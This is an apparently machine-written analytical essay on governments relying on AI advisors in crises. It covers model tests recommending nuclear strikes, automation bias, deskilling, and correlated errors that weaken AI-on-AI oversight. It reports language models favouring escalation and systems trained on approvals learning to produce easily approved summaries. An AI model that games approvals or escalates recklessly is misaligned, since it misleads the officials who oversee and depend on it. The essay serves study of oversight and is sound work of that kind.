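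These numbers differ from Payne's partly because he counted whole games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 47 percent of games would contain at least one. The rest of the difference may come from opponents who escalate in response, or from the goals and scenarios in his games. Because risk accumulates with repeated use, an advisor that gives reckless advice once in fifty answers may look safe on a questionnaire but become dangerous if ministers consult it thirty times in a crisis.

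Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so we don't know how officials would have answered the same questions. Their fixed options also left out much of diplomacy, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In a smaller check, they let the models reject the listed options and propose something else. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time suggesting cooperation with conditions. A model that seemed to oppose arms control may therefore have objected only to having to choose between cooperating and refusing.

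### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. All five answers on escalation matched for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, and turning it down would probably make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

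The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, increasing the share of nuclear answers by at most about eight percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only three models.

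In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Tests on newer models are mostly informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked several models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their country's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese and 21 times when they came from an invented country. It struck China in 10 of 12 trials when acting for the United States, but never struck the United States when acting for China. Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same family, did not show this pattern.

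One blogger's test of one dilemma is weak evidence about how these models would advise a real government, but it exposes a gap in simulations that use only invented countries, as Payne's did. A foreign ministry would need to test an advisor using the names of its own country and likely rivals, and test it again after every upgrade.

Some researchers want stricter limits. Matlin (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a wargame using language models should not inform planning or crisis response unless it has an auditable safety case, an argument for its safety that outsiders can check against evidence. Matlin would use such games mainly to find faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. League and Dawson also want AI players in wargames, if researchers calibrate them and run enough games to distinguish patterns from chance.

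### People who answer before they see the advice

Bad advice does less harm if people reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people do, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

After giving an initial answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisors as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more.

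In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as sex and skill at the practice task, they estimated that wrong advice from an AI changed the survey group's answers about 18 percent of the time and the cadets' answers about 8 percent of the time.

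The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well the advisor had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the advisor was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. For the public, the two figures were almost equal.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they could not isolate its effect. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The researchers had also surveyed the public three years earlier.

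Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people undervalue good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This figure needs caution because it appears to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those whose answer already agreed with the AI's. About half of the advice was correct, so taken literally the figure would mean people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

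The experiment is some evidence that haste alone does not make people defer to an AI. Even with only seconds to look, most people kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. But everyone had answered before seeing the advice, and the experiment cannot show how much answering first protected them. The reported results also do not isolate the effect of having seven seconds instead of ten, because the researchers varied the difficulty of the pictures too.

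### When human review makes good advice worse

Even a sceptical reviewer can do harm by overruling correct advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

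A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *e* be the share of an advisor's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review improves accuracy when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5 percent of the correct answers.

| Advisor's accuracy alone | Accuracy after human review |
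|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.8% |
| 98% | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but begins to reduce accuracy as the advisor improves. An organisation that measured only accuracy would eventually remove the reviewer, which strengthens the pressure to delegate.

However, mistakes are rarely equally harmful. With an advisor that is 98 percent accurate, the reviewer overturns 4.9 correct answers for every error corrected. Review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal means missing a useful opening and a wrong approval means an avoidable war. Governments can also reduce *f* by giving reviewers time and independent evidence, so that they overrule the advisor because they have found a mistake rather than because they feel uneasy.

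Much of the AI in these experiments is now outdated, so the average effect that Vaccaro and colleagues found may not apply to current systems. Their finding about whether the human or the AI performs better alone is harder to apply to strategy than to a task like recognising aircraft, because governments seldom learn whether their best diplomats or their AI would have made the better decision.

### What Patriot and Aegis crews learned to trust

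Armed forces have relied on automated air defences for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship equipped with the Navy's Aegis system, made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. More scepticism about the machine, which might have saved the airmen in Iraq, would not have prevented this shootdown.

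In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, found that Aegis crews put great effort into setting and testing rules for automatic fire in advance, so that the machine would carry out the captain's intentions. Patriot crews were more inclined to leave the judgment to the machine. The two systems protect different things and face different threats, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that reliance on a machine depends on how an organisation trains its crews as well as on the machine's design.

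Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's automation bias from an order to trust a system too much. They apply this distinction to Lavender, the Israeli system for marking suspected militants. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think early accounts that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, training reviewers to be more sceptical would have done little unless commanders also changed the rules.

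Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A ministry could plant false advice in exercises to keep its staff used to finding mistakes, but staff who expect planted errors may pay less attention once the exercise ends.

### Questioning an advisor with twelve hours to decide

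In the twelve-hour case, the government's question to its AI advisor sets a deadline, names particular countries, and may imply that the government wants to profit from the split. These features may have changed models' answers in the simulations. Ministers can have staff ask the question again without the deadline, with a neutral aim, or with the countries' names changed. If the advisor then stops recommending the secret offer, the ministers should find out which detail made the difference and whether it ought to matter.

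Ministers can also repeat the original question. Suppose the advisor would recommend the offer in 60 percent of runs and advise against it in the rest. Ministers who ask once will get what looks like a definite answer, but if they ask five times, there is about a 91 percent chance that the answers will not all match. Five matching answers would make it less likely that the recommendation was due to chance, but all five could still be wrong for the same reason. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions that following good testing practices does not show that a model is fit to inform national-security decisions.

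These checks take minutes, so a government could make them even if it had only an hour to decide. But they would also give ministers more to read, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. So it would be better for staff to report only whether the recommendation changed, and why.

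The lack of real stakes weakens these findings about models less than those about people, because a language model answers a written question in both a test and a crisis and loses nothing in either. The exact percentages would probably differ for a real advisor, which would have its own instructions, documents and tools. But models have given unstable answers in several studies with different designs, so a government should assume that its own advisor will too until tests show otherwise.

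For people, stakes could matter a great deal. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey suffers no consequences, but a minister afraid of starting a war might be more careful, or more eager to accept someone else's answer. Games can still affect officials, though. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in nuclear war. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The article recommends experimental wargames to study decision-support AI. To study the twelve-hour case, researchers could give officials the same advisor with twelve, three or one hours to decide, and ask half of them to write down their own view first.

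The West Point results apply best when analysts have the full twelve hours and can check the advisor's claims. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because part of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could verify the advice by looking. Those rounds most closely match the case where analysts have one hour and no team can finish a check.

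## Skill loss in medicine, aviation and government staffs

The West Point cadets could recognise most aircraft without help, so they could check the machine's advice against their own judgment. An official who has relied on an AI advisor for years may no longer be able to do this. Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task, would make delegation hard to reverse. Most of the evidence for deskilling comes from industrial plants, hospitals and cockpits.

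### The operator kept for emergencies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators of automated plants lose their skills. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the system and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

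Thinking skills also fade without use. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results. Operators who ran a plant by hand also kept a mental picture of its current state, and some arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it. Someone who must take over at once has no time for that. Likewise, a foreign ministry that had left the daily study of two rivals to its AI advisor would spend part of a twelve-hour window learning the current situation.

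Monitoring the machine is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking it has no good way to know whose decision to accept when they disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

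### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the clinics used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with AI-free examinations from the three months after.

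The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) on the later AI-free days. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused without it.

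This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors. However, their total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study, which counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the clinics room for more diagnostic patients. These extra patients came from waiting lists, though, and may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustments missed.

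On the days with AI, the doctors also found adenomas in fewer patients, 25.3 percent compared with 28.4 percent before the software arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something may have lowered detection in every examination, with or without AI, or the doctors may have paid less attention and the software only partly made up for it. The study cannot show which explanation is right. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

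Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, gives this some support. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The differences were not statistically significant, though the results do not rule out a moderate decline. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that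 the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result would be evidence of a habit that doctors can break, and weaker evidence of lasting dependence.

The Norwegian trial also tested whether less experienced doctors learn from AI. Seven of them found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they had the software and 39.5 percent with it. Once it was removed, the figure was 36.3 percent, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this was no better than at the start. The software therefore had no clear effect on the doctors' skill, although some of them did few examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better than those trained without it, but it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or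 erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of evidence on AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that cannot establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation has a much longer record with automation. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, trainees learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but became much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

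For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as navigating without the flight computer and noticing faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. On full autopilot, the pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks, so Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

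The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and other research is less reassuring about hand-flying skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach manually, and accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. Self-assessment may therefore be a poor test of whether an organisation could still do without its machines.

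Government staff work is more like tracking an aircraft's position and spotting a false instrument reading than flying by hand. If the comparison holds, the skills ministers would need to question an AI advisor are the kind that fade fastest. But pilots practise a fixed set of procedures, and an examiner can tell whether they got them right. It is much harder to test whether a diplomat has become worse at reading a rival's intentions.

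### Institutions that stop training successors

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members do, by not replacing those who leave. Suppose a ministry hires two analysts a year. Each takes eight years to learn to judge a rival government's behaviour, then stays another twelve, so the ministry has 16 learners and 24 experts. If AI takes over the junior work and hiring stops, the number of experts stays at 24 for eight years, because the remaining learners replace the experts who leave. Then it falls by two a year. Even if the ministry resumes hiring as soon as the decline begins, its first new experts will not be ready for another eight years, when only eight of the old ones will remain.

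During the first eight years, the ministry would save money and see no loss of expertise. Bainbridge's concern about successors applies here because people learn from junior work, even though it may look like a waste of a clever graduate's time. A young analyst learns to recognize a weak argument by drafting a paper and hearing a senior colleague criticize it.

Governments can lose records as well as skills. Staff who draft a policy paper leave some of the objections and rejected options in files and in their colleagues' memories. If an AI advisor drafts it, the reasons for leaving out an option may exist only inside the system, and an upgrade could erase them. A later official who wanted to challenge the policy would have to ask the advisor why the government had adopted it.

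The argument so far rests on invented numbers. Two recent articles about military staffs make similar arguments, also without measuring the effect. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on his experience as a staff officer in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community. He says staff work in these institutions has changed little since 1956 and wants much more of it automated, but he warns that too much automation would erode critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. He divides a typical assignment into five stages: receiving the task, assigning it, analysing the problem, producing a paper or briefing, and following up. An agency could probably automate assigning and following up without losing much skill. Automating analysis is riskier, because many strategic assignments are ambiguous and officers learn to handle them by doing the analysis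 themselves.

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly making independent judgments, and that routine use of AI advice takes away the opportunities to do so. They want military academies to teach officers to record their reasoning and challenge one another's conclusions, and commands to keep a fallback that works without AI. Their account of how judgment forms is plausible, but it does not show how much practice a commander needs or how quickly the ability fades.

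Doctors may also defer to an AI even when they have lost no skill. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong must defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. An official would face the same pressure, and one who always agreed would gradually get out of practice at disagreeing.

### A tipping point in shared knowledge

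*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models how a whole community could lose knowledge in this way. It distinguishes general knowledge from knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to understand both how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. People usually learn the two together, and their effort adds a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes his own software and may post the solution for others.

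An accurate AI advisor answers people's specific questions without the effort of working out the answer. Each person benefits and hardly notices that they no longer make their small contribution to general knowledge. But general knowledge needs constant renewal, because diseases, markets and governments change. People also gain less from learning about their own case when they have less general knowledge to draw on, so a shortage discourages the effort that would repair it. Once general knowledge falls below a critical level, it and the effort to learn decline together. In the model, AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate but worse off if it is very accurate.

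A much simpler calculation than the economists' shows how a threshold works. Suppose a community's knowledge of a foreign country stands at 100 units, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and its experts add 10 units a year to replace it. Suppose also that the experts stop contributing if the stock falls below 50 units, because the subject is no longer worth their effort. If AI reduces their contribution to 6 units a year, the stock gradually falls towards 60 and levels off. If AI reduces it to 4, the stock heads towards 40 but drops below 50 in the eighteenth year. The experts then stop contributing, and the remaining knowledge slowly disappears. The two cases look alike for years, so the threshold is hard to see coming.

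*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the economists' model, including that nobody has measured its key parameter, how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. The model can allow for AI that adds knowledge, according to MIT's summary, but public knowledge still erodes unless that contribution is very strong. For a government, it also matters whether its own people understand what the AI has added, since knowledge that only the advisor can use does not help them question its advice.

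The economists propose that policymakers temporarily halt agentic AI until knowledge has recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. According to the critique, this is politically infeasible. It would be especially hard among rivals, since a country that made its advisors less accurate would give the others an advantage. The economists' model also includes milder protections. Collective knowledge lasts longer where people pool what they learn effectively, and where they must keep learning, as in professions with mandatory training. Armed forces and diplomatic services can require such training for their own staff without waiting for a rival to do the same.

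### How one delegation makes the next refusal harder

In the twelve-hour case, six teams, each taking 1.5 hours per claim, can check all 40 claims before the offer expires. Suppose that for the four years before such an opening, every other opening closes within an hour. The teams cannot finish a check that quickly, so ministers rely on the AI advisor and give the teams other work. Each year without practice makes the teams 20 percent slower and adds six months to the retraining they would need. The table shows what happens when the twelve-hour opening arrives.

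| Years without practice | Hours per check | Claims checked in 12 hours | Chance of missing one false claim | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 40 | 0% | None |
| 1 | 1.8 | 36 | 10% | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.2 | 30 | 25% | 1 year |
| 3 | 2.6 | 24 | 40% | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.1 | 18 | 55% | 2 years |

After four years, the government has enough time to judge the advice but no longer has staff who can do it. Retraining them would take two years, and the offer expires in twelve hours. Ministers can still refuse, but they would give up an opportunity that their teams could once have assessed. If they accept, the teams go a fifth year without practice, and ministers will have more to lose by refusing next time. Dependence on the advisor is therefore easy to increase and hard to reverse. Relying on it was reasonable each time, but doing so when decisions were rushed has left the government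 unable to judge advice even when it has more time.

The speed of the ratchet depends entirely on the invented rate of decay. At 5 percent a year, the teams could still check 36 claims after four years, and ministers would have plenty of time to notice the problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a similar process in whole institutions. In that simulation, people pass a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures also come from assumptions, so they aren't evidence of how quickly real institutions decline.

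Skill loss also depends on how people use AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes work that people produce with AI but could not reproduce or check themselves as a debt, which they repay through deliberate practice. In its model, using AI only as a tutor or to check one's own reasoning creates no debt. The teams in the example could have used the advisor this way during the four years, by working through its past recommendations after each deadline passed.

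### Scheduled practice and its costs

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely had to step in. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend similar AI-free sessions for doctors and separate audits of their work with and without AI. Aviation rules already limit how long pilots can go without practice. Pilots may fly by sight without passengers after almost two years of inactivity, but they may fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after no more than six months.

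A government could set a similar limit for its analysts. If each of the six teams did a twelve-hour exercise four times a year, the total would be 288 team-hours, which is much less time than two years of retraining. It is unknown whether four exercises would be enough, but the pilots' decline after four months suggests that one a year would be too few.

Airlines show how hard it can be to protect such practice. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey in which only 36 percent of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Manual practice has its own risks, which European regulators recommend assessing first, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. In medicine, a patient examined on an AI-free day may lose the benefit of the software. Practising on past crises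 puts nobody at risk, but it teaches less, since analysts may already know how the crisis ended.

A parallel human team would get more realistic practice. It would work on current questions without AI, and ministers would see its answers beside the advisor's. The team would only need to be good enough to notice when something was wrong, not better than the AI. Asking the same people to work out their own answers and check the AI's may not work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A separate team avoids this problem but costs more, and a ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut it if it found nothing wrong for a few years.

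### Oversight that keeps people in practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) brings these concerns together in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an AI agent's work all day gradually lose the knowledge and attention they would need to object. Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also make the AI worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

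They propose changes for both developers and the organisations that use AI.

- Overseers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and can choose to work without it.
- At important moments, the software asks what evidence would change their minds.
- Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it.
- Managers plant known errors in the output and give people who miss them a break or more training.
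- Those who approve the work do not benefit from its approval, and nobody sets them targets for volume.

Much of this would suit a ministry, since a good official needs time and protection from blame as well as skill. Mitchell and colleagues take many of the measures from earlier research but have not tested the full set together. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Planted errors are also disputed. Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. A ministry could reduce that risk by telling staff that errors are planted and revealing each one before anyone acts on it.

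Most of these measures take time, which is scarce when a government must decide quickly. They are better suited to routine work between crises, when a slower answer does little harm and staff can build the judgment they will need later. But a government that uses the same advisor every day would have to accept being slower than its rivals on ordinary business as well.

### Lost skills that nobody missed

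People have given up many skills without regretting it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points to a long history of similar alarms about new technology. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with calculators and autopilot. They call this "skill reallocation", because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths can spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about them. An analyst freed from sorting reports might likewise spend the time talking to foreign officials. Van de Sande and colleagues think reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is missing or misleading.

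Mitchell and colleagues reply that earlier tools such as search engines left people to evaluate the results, whereas AI agents take actions that people must authorise. The calculator comparison also has limits, because calculators rarely make mistakes, anyone can check one against another, and no foreign power gains by corrupting them. An AI advisor on foreign policy is much harder to check, and a rival has a strong incentive to manipulate it.

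This suggests that a government can let some skills lapse but should pay to keep others. Its analysts may no longer need to transcribe intercepted calls or translate speeches without AI, provided somebody spot-checks the results. But they would still need to know a rival country well enough to recognise when a recommendation makes no sense, and they cannot learn that after the offer arrives.

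## Shared errors between AI advisors and the systems they assess

A ministry with too few analysts to check its AI advisor could ask a second AI system to do it. In the one-hour version of the twelve-hour case, no human team can finish a check, so the ministry may have no other option. But the second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors.

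A government's AI advisor can also share errors with a rival's AI. Suppose the rival's AI mistakes a military exercise for preparations to attack, and the advisor has to judge whether the alarm is justified. If the advisor was built similarly, it may predict the rival's reaction well because it would have reacted the same way. For the same reason, it may fail to notice that the alarm is false.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

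*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

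A model grading without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong. An advisor might therefore underestimate a rival system more capable than itself.

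Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone. An older measure, error consistency, counts only agreement beyond that level:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

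Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. They had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to questions from a set of 8,707. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent.

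Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models by ability and found that the more capable ones were more similar to their peers from other developers. They could not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because they would have had to make a model less similar without making it worse. Their measure also requires multiple-choice questions, but most strategic advice is open-ended.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent.

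Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three different companies, judged which of two AI responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general test, each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. On 300 pairs about safety, the average correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, while the models individually averaged 71 percent.

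Some of this likeness may come from faulty answer keys. Suppose each model answers 4 percent of questions wrong, independently of the others, and 4 percent of the reference answers are also wrong. Models that answer correctly where the reference is wrong are all marked as mistaken on the same questions, and the measured correlation between their errors is about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 percent of the reference answers made little difference, but they tested this on five weaker models, each prompted in two ways. Those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong reference answers hardly matter.

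Forecasting is closer to what a foreign ministry needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about past events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But even independent forecasters can have errors this highly correlated, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. Two people who independently guessed 30 or 70 percent at random for a series of coin tosses would have errors that correlate at 0.86. The study is better evidence about accuracy than about shared errors. A crowd of human forecasters had about half the average squared error of the best model, though the crowd could follow the news and the models saw only the question and its background.

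### Why systems from different companies are alike

Spiro suggests three causes. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, including its popular stories and misconceptions. They then use human ratings to teach the models what a helpful answer looks like, and raters at different companies may reward similar habits. Nearly all the leading models also use the same basic design, the transformer.

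Some developers also train models on other models' output, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Customers may not know about such links. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting a Google model with one from the company Writer, but they found that the two models gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Governments that buy from different companies may therefore still get closely related systems.

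Nobody has established how much each cause contributes to shared errors. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that replacing the transformer with another design may not make models differ much. Hossain and colleagues retrained three small models with a common form of reinforcement learning, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this form of training alone is unlikely to explain the correlation.

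### What agreement between two advisors is worth

Let p₁ and p₂ be how often each of two advisors is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two advisors are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.4 percent. The table applies the formula to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong advisors must give the same answer.

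| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Advisors disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | One advisor's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

If a minister's two AI advisors are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a one in eighty chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that chance is about one in fourteen. The advisors also agree on 93 percent of questions instead of 82 percent, so they seem more reliable. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity among AI systems on a novel or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

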